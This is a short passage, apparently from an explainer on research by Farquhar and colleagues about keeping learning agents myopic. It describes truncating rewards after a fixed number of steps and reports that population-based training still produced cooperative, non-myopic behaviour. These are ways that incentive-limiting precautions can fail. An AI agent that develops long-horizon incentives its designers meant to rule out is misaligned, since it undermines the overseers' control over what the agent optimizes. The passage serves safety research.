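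For agents that need to look a few steps ahead, Farquhar and colleagues describe a firmer alternative: ignoring all rewards after a fixed number of steps. Because the number of steps is an integer, a meta-gradient cannot tune it. Neither precaution protects against an outer loop that copies whole agents, since population-based training produced cooperation in the game even when it tuned only the learning rate.
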